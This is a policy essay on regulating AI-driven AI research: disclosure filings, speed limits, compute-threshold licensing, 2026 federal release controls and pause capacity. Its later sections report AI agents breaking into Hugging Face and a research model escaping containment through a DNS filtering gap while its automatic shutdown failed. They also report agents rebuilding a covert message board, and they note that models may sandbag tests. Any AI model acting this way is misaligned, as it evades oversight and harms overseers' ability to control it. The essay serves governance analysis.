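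Staff surveys are a poor substitute. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Even an accurate survey would not settle how much AI speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough to double it.

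### Disclosure: ARI's quarterly and four-day filings

The mildest proposals for limiting automated AI research call only for disclosure, which doesn't restrict the research. Stricter ones call for tests or waiting periods, and the strictest call for a cap on the speed of progress or a ban. The most detailed disclosure scheme comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 for relying on transparency alone.

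ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* adapts two forms that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission: the 10-Q, a quarterly report, and the 8-K, which covers important events between quarters. A handful of large developers would have to report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and file within four business days of discovering a material change.

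The main measure would be the share of computing power a developer devotes to autonomous work in each of four categories. An inspector could check this against the developer's records. ARI would accept developers' own estimates, such as the hours of human research a model replaced, only as a supplement, which seems wise given METR's criticism of the Anthropic survey.

Developers would also report what share of the autonomous work a person had examined, and whether that oversight was meaningful. ARI's test for meaningful oversight has four parts: whether people can and do step in before the company uses a result, whether the work arrives slowly enough for them to assess each automated action, whether they have enough information to check that the system is safe, and whether the review rules keep people in control of the system's decisions.

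Suppose a developer reports in April that agents use 20% of its research computing and that staff examine half of the agents' results. On a Monday in May, it discovers that a new model has raised the agents' share to 45%, and that staff examine a tenth of the results. Under ARI's scheme, the developer would have to tell the government by Friday instead of waiting for the July report. If the change had triggered any response under its safety framework, the developer would have to describe that response in the filing. The regulator could then examine the developer or tighten its reporting duties.

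The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for the category that covers safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure by itself. Many reporting rules create an incentive to avoid looking for bad news, and this approach should reduce that incentive.

The scheme has some gaps. ARI gives no figure for what counts as a material change and leaves the measurement rules to the regulator. Computing power could also be a misleading measure, because an agent might have a decisive idea while using very little of it. The filings would not slow a developer down, though ARI's separate emergency powers could. Even so, governments would learn much more from the filings than they do now. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal research use or don't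 specify which figures to report.

### Testing a model before it helps build the next one

A stricter rule would make a developer test each model before using it to develop a successor. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica, a technology writer cautious about new regulation, finds this practical in principle. But he asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. Chan and colleagues suggest that accredited auditors or government bodies could evaluate models before internal use, and that some of the work should take place on networks with no outside connection.

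Anthropic supports part of this. Amodei wants a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Such a law would depend on tests that a scheming model might recognise, so it would probably catch dangerous abilities more reliably than hidden aims.

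### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. He called the wait an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

A 14-day wait slows progress more when each round of development is shorter. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, and its research stopped completely during the wait, each round would take 104 days and progress would slow by about 13%. If a round took 30 days, progress would slow by about a third. In the accelerating example above, adding 14 days to each of the nine doublings would delay the tenfold speed-up by about four months.

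These numbers are upper limits, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. One advantage of the wait is that it matters more as the loop gets faster. In Ord's terms, it sets a minimum generation time for any loop that depends on a newly trained model. It does much less to slow improvements that don't need a new model, such as better tools for a model the company already uses.

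The wait is also voluntary. Anthropic judges which models advance the frontier and which research is meant to improve future models, and it can end the experiment at any time. An embedded evaluator could check whether the company followed its own rule but could not force the company to continue the experiment.

Some proposals would go much further and require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for internal research. Lorica is unconvinced, because public use may not reveal what happens when a model gets access to a lab's research tools and training systems. He considers a short delay to finish safety tests a reasonable compromise.

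### A cap on speed, or a ban

A speed limit would cap how much AI capabilities could increase in a given period. GovAI's summary lists this as an option for governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

The METR study shows how hard a cap would be to enforce. If a law limited companies to 1.5 times their earlier pace of progress, Anthropic would be well within the limit by METR's lowest estimate. It would also comply if METR counted other companies' models. By the highest estimate, it would be progressing at almost twice the limit. A company facing a large fine would contest the choice of method. A regulator could instead cap the share of computing power used for autonomous research, which would be easier to audit, but companies could respond by making their agents more efficient.

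The strictest proposals would ban all recursive self-improvement, or the development of superintelligence. Ord mentions the possibility of banning only certain approaches to recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

### Does a coding assistant count?

Lorica asks whether it counts as recursive self-improvement when a coding assistant, at an engineer's request, makes the program that trains the company's models run 5% faster. He then asks whether it would count if the assistant had also run the experiments and picked the best result. He isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition.

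The obvious definitions are either too broad or too narrow. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include research in which people still do almost all the work, and a ban on that would outlaw ordinary programming tools. Lorica distinguishes a single limited improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. That is closer to what people fear, but the assistant's 5% speedup arguably counts as both, since a faster training program helps to produce the next assistant.

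A better approach is to measure the combined effect of all the assistance, since thousands of AI assistants might cross a threshold that one would not. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's safety framework. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

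Legislators could use the same idea. The assistant's work would count toward the disclosed share of research that AI does, but it would trigger restrictions only if total acceleration passed a threshold or people stopped reviewing the results. No one would have to decide whether each use of a coding tool was recursive self-improvement.

This answer still depends on who measures. Anthropic said in its November share filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. Anthropic later said that it did meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A law based on a threshold would therefore need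 an outside body to decide when a company had reached it.

### The critics' case and the best answer to it

Many critics doubt that the loop will run away. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites François Chollet, an AI researcher, among those who expect fundamental limits or diminishing returns to prevent it. The economic model is compatible with this view because the low ends of two of its ranges fall below 1, though every central estimate is above 1. If the critics are right, a cap would impose costs to prevent something that would not happen anyway.

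If they are wrong, a cap would still have drawbacks. By slowing AI research, it could delay medical cures by years. AI also helps with safety research, and a company can't easily slow other AI research without slowing that too, because both use the same models and often the same code. Rivals abroad might not slow down. Chan and colleagues, who favour preparing such limits, warn that a government could abuse a badly designed limit by slowing every company except a favourite.

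Some people also distrust Anthropic's warning because of who is giving it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* calls the warning "politically fraught" because Anthropic wants to slow a race in which it is a front-runner. Anthropic's stake in the race is a good reason to want independent measurements, but it doesn't show that the warning is false.

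The best answer to the sceptics is to start with disclosure and make any stricter limit depend on what the companies report. ARI points out that the filings would help show whether automation produces runaway acceleration or stalls. If it stalled, the cap would never apply, and the companies would have spent only the time needed to complete the filings.

But the conditional approach works only if legislators pass the stricter limit in advance. In the accelerating example, a regulator with three quarterly filings would see that progress had sped up by at least 70%, and would have about eight months left before progress was ten times as fast. That is enough time for the regulator to use an existing power, but probably not for legislators to create one. The answer is also much weaker against the objection about foreign rivals, because better information from American companies would not resolve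 it.

### Has anyone else campaigned for a limit?

If AI could never cause mass deaths or escape human control, faster AI research would mostly be good. Caps and bans are therefore among the clearest examples of measures supported mainly out of concern about catastrophe. Another argument for them is that a company or government with a sudden, overwhelming lead could escape the usual checks on its power. Disclosure has more uses, since economists, investors and defence planners all want to know how fast AI is improving.

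Anthropic, the most prominent campaigner for a speed limit, would itself have to obey it. Amodei mainly argues from the danger of losing control, so his campaign is not evidence of support beyond people worried about catastrophe. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want a law, because a company that waits 14 days alone gives its competitors a 14-day advantage, and a law would make them wait too. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, but a company can support guardrails in general without accepting a speed limit.

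AI researchers have the most direct stake, because the companies are trying to automate their jobs. Few people work at the frontier, and they have unusual bargaining power, which in Olson's theory makes them easy to organise. However, many own shares in their employers and would profit if automation succeeded. Disclosure would do little to protect their jobs, and a 14-day wait would do not much more. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write the GovAI paper, which shows that some insiders take the danger seriously. But the paper is about loss of control and unchecked power rather than their own employment, and helping to write it doesn't amount to campaigning.

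Investors have good reason to want disclosure, because a company whose research suddenly accelerates may be worth far more or may face new restrictions. But Anthropic's share filing suggests that securities law already gives them some of this information, so they need a separate AI law less. They also stand to lose money from a cap, at least while they hold shares in the fastest companies.

Security officials might want to know about a sudden acceleration in an American or Chinese lab. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. The defence news site Defense One covered ARI's scheme in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which is a sign of interest rather than support. Officials who believe their own country is ahead may well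 want the filings but oppose the cap.

None of the main proposals for a limit came from a union, an investors' association or a security agency. This is only weak evidence that such groups are inactive, because they often lobby without publishing plans of their own. But it does mean that the proposed limits mostly address the dangers their designers fear, with few provisions on jobs or investment that might give other groups a reason to support them.

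## Licensing triggered by computing power

A licence would give an authority control over individual models, whereas a speed limit would apply to a company's research as a whole. A licensing law has to define which models need approval, and most proposals set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. Developers can estimate that amount before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

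### Estimating training computation

A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

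6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta published the same figure. It is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in US state laws.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate of training operations. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

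A regulator can check the amount of computation a developer reports against the developer's hardware. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A run of that size shows up in electricity bills and chip purchases.

### Thresholds for reporting and for approval

A licensing law makes developers wait for permission once a model crosses a computing power threshold, whereas a reporting law only requires them to give the government information. The same threshold can be used in either law, but a badly chosen one does much more damage in a licensing law. The developer of a harmless model may lose months of sales waiting for approval, instead of just filling in some forms, so it has a much stronger reason to stop training just below the threshold.

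President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and to share the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. According to PPC Land, the review system he created in June 2026 closely resembled the one he had abolished, except that participation was voluntary. A month earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had urged him to make AI companies report under the same 1950 law.

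The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't need approval before release. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

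California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for their disclosure duties at 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in the vetoed SB 1047. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, as well as the original training. ARI's blueprint for a federal law also uses 10²⁶, but it covers only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

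Developers do not need approval to cross any of these thresholds. The closest the United States came to a licence based on computation was an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of private models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but about a year later it wanted this kind of power over Anthropic.

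### Why the count misses more models over time

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model beat Llama 3.1 on most of the company's tests. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 and took less than a tenth of the computation to train. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

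A fixed threshold can catch the first developer to build a dangerous model but miss later developers who build equivalent models with less computing power. This is a serious weakness if the danger is misuse, because the later models would be just as useful to a terrorist.

Computation after training causes a different problem. Many models give better answers when they reason for longer, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models handle 10 trillion tokens a day. If the models used 100 billion parameters for each token, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would perform 10²⁶ operations every 50 days. None of those operations would count towards a training threshold if they were all used to answer customers' requests.

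One alternative to a computing threshold is to regulate developers by their size, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 Carnegie paper. In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended covering any frontier developer that spent $100 million a year on computation for training or earned $500 million a year from AI. It argued that a system's abilities depend partly on the software around the model, so any test based on the model alone could become obsolete. In a later blueprint, it returned to a test based on computation and kept the spending test as a second condition. Spending tests also miss cheap models. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

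Tests of what a model can do could also replace the compute threshold. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. Such a definition would better reflect how dangerous a model is, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide which training runs to license, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A model might also deliberately underperform on the tests. Training computation is still the best available trigger for any rule that applies before or during training.

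### Who could refuse a release

The main US proposals differ over who, if anyone, could keep a finished model off the market. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, in the same week that two members of Congress released the draft Great American AI Act. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The table compares the blueprint with three other schemes. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body.

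| Proposal | Models covered | Evaluator | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing |
| Amodei's aviation-style proposal | Above a compute threshold | A government agency or authorised private body | The government, before or after release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier models; threshold undefined | CAISI | Nobody |
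| ARI's blueprint | Over 10²⁶ operations, from developers that spend $100 million a year on training | Government examiners at first | The government for 72 hours, then a court |

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that released a model without joining the Energy Department's testing programme would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But the department would have no power to refuse a model that did badly in testing. It would report its findings and send Congress proposals for permanent oversight.

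Amodei wants something much closer to a licence. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over those risks, and with safeguards against political favouritism.

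He also gives a reason to be careful about writing detailed conditions into law. Anthropic found that low-value requirements in its own voluntary rules could take up 95% of the effort, while the rules left out some of the largest risks. A company can change its own rules much more easily than Congress can change a statute.

OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release but wouldn't let CAISI block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI had enough staff to test only two models at once and five developers submitted models in the same month, three models could reach the public without a finished test. OpenAI also accepts legal liability for severe harms, which could discourage reckless releases, but its blueprint leaves lawmakers to set the standard of liability.

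None of the four proposals would require a developer to get permission before training. An authority with the power to refuse a release could defend a refusal in court by showing that the model had broken into a test network. A refusal based on loss of control would be much more open to challenge because, as Khan points out, there is no accepted way to measure it.

### Federal control over releases in 2026

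While Congress considered these ideas, the Trump administration started controlling model releases without a licensing law. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave only selected organisations access because of the model's hacking abilities. The White House soon opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order has no compute threshold and disclaims any mandatory licensing.

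Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone.

The department relaxed the controls on June 26, letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. According to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. The remaining controls ended on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

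OpenAI received a request rather than an order. The company agreed to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). About 20 customers had access, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026), and the Commerce Department cleared a wider release in early July.

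Later that month the administration began choosing who received new models early, which companies had previously decided themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of CNBC's reporting, also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases, though this is hard to reconcile with what happened to GPT-5.6.

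The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. The White House Accord of September 29 added no formal licence. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) described the accord as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws.

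### The legal basis

The order to Anthropic relied on export-control law. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never applied export controls to access to an AI model.

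Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal case novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. But it restricted foreigners of every nationality and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also cited the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a better fit.

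It is harder for the department to decide whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. But a user of Fable sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The department explained in its 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

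The department's best reply is probably that foreign users could copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. But the export rules don't treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

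A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Even if the department is right, export law gives it no obvious power over a model that only Americans use or over training inside the country.

The limits on GPT-5.6 had even less formal basis, because OpenAI had agreed to a request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. That is plausible, since OpenAI accepted the limits two weeks after Anthropic, its main rival, had to take its best models offline. Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the October article on the secret framework, so the two are not independent support for the claim that a licensing system exists.

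A durable licensing system would need an act of Congress, because no agency has clear authority to run one. It would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. If judges treat a model's code or output as protected speech, officials would have to apply clear standards, decide quickly, and justify each refusal in court.

### Support from outside the AI safety world

The events of 2026 are strong evidence that some people who aren't worried about catastrophe also want control over releases. Trump had promised to remove restrictions on AI, but his administration held back two companies' models because it feared hacking. A model that helped criminals disrupt banks or hospitals would worry security officials even if it could never escape human control.

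Security agencies also get a concentrated benefit from early access. They can use a new model to find flaws in government systems before attackers have it, and they help choose which companies get access next. In Wilson's terms, this makes them a much more promising constituency than the general public. But the June order measures only hacking ability, so officials could clear a model that deceived its testers if its hacking ability was mediocre. No security agency has publicly asked for a law requiring approval before training.

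Several outside groups accept some government power to stop a release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told CGTN (2026) that the government must be able to block unacceptably dangerous systems. That position is unsurprising from an organisation that works on extreme risks. The Center for American Progress is better evidence of wider support because it is a left-leaning think tank with a broad agenda. It wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

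Other critics object mainly to how the administration has used its power. Brennan Center (2026) called the Fable ban chaotic. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework. The coalition included groups from both left and right, but they were asking for openness, so a group could sign while opposing licensing altogether.

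The large developers are divided. Anthropic supports a power to block releases, including its own, while OpenAI said the government's handling of GPT-5.6 shouldn't become the long-term default. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation. Companies can plan more easily for a published rule with a known deadline than for a private letter that takes effect at once.

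Developers of open models have more to lose from licensing than developers who keep their weights private. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the government can't reverse the release. Regulators would therefore have to settle every doubt about an open model before approving it, whereas a company with private weights could release a model provisionally and withdraw it if something went wrong.

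Foreign competition is another common objection. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models. US licensing also couldn't stop people from downloading a Chinese model with published weights. This objection is strongest when the foreign model is about as capable as the one an American company has to hold back.

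### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the agency that is supposed to regulate it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics of AI licensing have cited this argument since May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A company that already has lawyers, safety teams and friendly officials can get a licence far more easily than a first-time applicant.

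Critics could point to the secret framework as a good example. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big companies had seen the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Secrecy also invites suspicion about individual decisions. S&P Global says a member of Congress asked the export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the order to Anthropic. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the report, but said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk.

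Politicians could also use licensing for their own ends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives a new model to one party's national committee before an election and withholds it from the other's. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models, which makes it harder to show that the restriction was impartial.

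Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold exempts small companies. If a company spends $100 million a year on training, a hypothetical $2 million evaluation adds only 2% to that spending. This answers the objection about cost fairly well, but not the one about delay. A large company can sell its existing models while it waits for approval, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. Khan makes the related point that audits and evaluations under OpenAI's blueprint would work like a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier. How much that matters would depend on the threshold and on who pays, neither of which OpenAI specified.

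Better rules could reduce the danger of capture. ARI proposes that the government set the standards and examine developers itself. If private evaluators later took over some of the work, developers would pay them through a fund controlled by the regulator, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. With published criteria and quick access to a court, new companies could also see what they had to prove and challenge an unfair refusal. The capture objection is therefore much stronger against the administration's current practice than against a public licensing law.

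Small companies could still lose this protection over time. As training became more efficient, a regulator would have to lower the compute threshold to keep covering the same dangerous abilities, and more start-ups would then need licences. Keeping ARI's $100 million spending test would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

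## The capacity to pause development

Licensing determines whether a company may train or release a model. Sometimes a company or a government also has to stop work that has already begun, for instance if a model in training starts breaking into other computers. A country could keep the capacity to pause for decades without using it. Debates often confuse having this capacity with pausing, but someone who thinks a pause today would be a mistake may still want the government to be able to order one next year.

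### The five parts

The capacity to pause AI development requires someone with authority to stop the work, a trigger for using that authority, a technical means of stopping, a way to verify that the work has stopped, and a rule for restarting it.

Stock exchanges have all five. US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, except near the end of the day. Their rules give them the authority to do this, their computers stop the trading, every trader can see the halt, and everyone knows when trading will resume. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that exchanges wrote such rules in calm conditions so that nobody would have to decide in a panic.

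An AI pause is harder to verify because outsiders can't see whether a company has stopped training. It is also harder to end, since nobody knows in advance how long it will take to fix whatever went wrong.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also separate technical control (whether anyone can stop a system) from institutional control (whether a particular person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). They want companies to publicly name that person, and either to show that the stop has worked under independent observation or to admit that nobody has tested it. In 2026, one of OpenAI's automatic stops failed when the company needed it, which supports their emphasis on testing.

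### OpenAI's August and September pauses

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources into safety work.

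In its August 18 statement, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the public seems to have learned of it only after it had ended. The statement named no outsider who had confirmed the pause.

The trigger was partly the break-in and partly early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company never plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Authority over a pause presumably rests with executives who also have to keep up with competitors.

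OpenAI restarted its research jobs one at a time, as each met stricter rules on isolation from the internet and other systems. Safety research had priority. The restart rule was fairly clear for most jobs, but the largest run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment", and the company didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

The second pause followed a research model's escape on September 20. The model was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half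 hours before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming the fix and having people attack the system again to look for weaknesses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI would not resume training the model that escaped and planned a new run to replace it.

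Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1, after 11 days. That count starts from the escape. OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), so that pause may have lasted less than a week.

During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more permanent restart rule, under which companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run that went wrong, but it relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.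 An outside reviewer with the power to reject such documents might have questioned that assumption.

### What the 35-second figure measures

By November OpenAI had built a better system for stopping model output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model generates output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

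*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to update, and OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software running the model rejects every request until the service returns. This should prevent a repeat of September, when a shutdown failed and the model kept running.

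The 35 seconds cover only the last step. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged suspicious activity. Staff were then expected to pause the job if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Stopping a job could therefore still take about an hour, although 凤凰网 reports that the monitors can pause high-risk jobs directly. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did.

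Recognising a problem can take far longer than an hour. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the summer's escapes in a brief that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. A technical switch would not have helped during those weeks, because nobody saw a reason to use it. When the company wiped a message board the agents had been using to communicate between runs, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

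Control Room weakens the argument that a legal shutdown duty like the one in California's SB 1047 would be technically impossible for a large developer to meet. Two years after the veto, a leading developer had voluntarily built much of what the bill would have required, at least for its own research.

### Amodei's September call

A company can stop its own work but not its competitors'. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult.

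Dario Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the next day. He called for slower improvement in AI capabilities but explicitly did not ask companies to halt training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

He had changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because the Hugging Face agents had worked together on attacks that nobody had requested. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not claim that current models could do this.

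Amodei also said he had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by waiting. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on alignment.

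His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would provide the verification that OpenAI's pauses lacked. But none of the steps specified an ability or rate of progress that would trigger a slowdown, and the limits on progress depended on competitors agreeing to them.

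Such agreements are legally risky because antitrust law restricts competitors from jointly holding back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. TechSpot reported within weeks that Altman's backing for the plan had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A statute imposing the same limit on every company would avoid this problem.

### Anthropic's delay and the five principles

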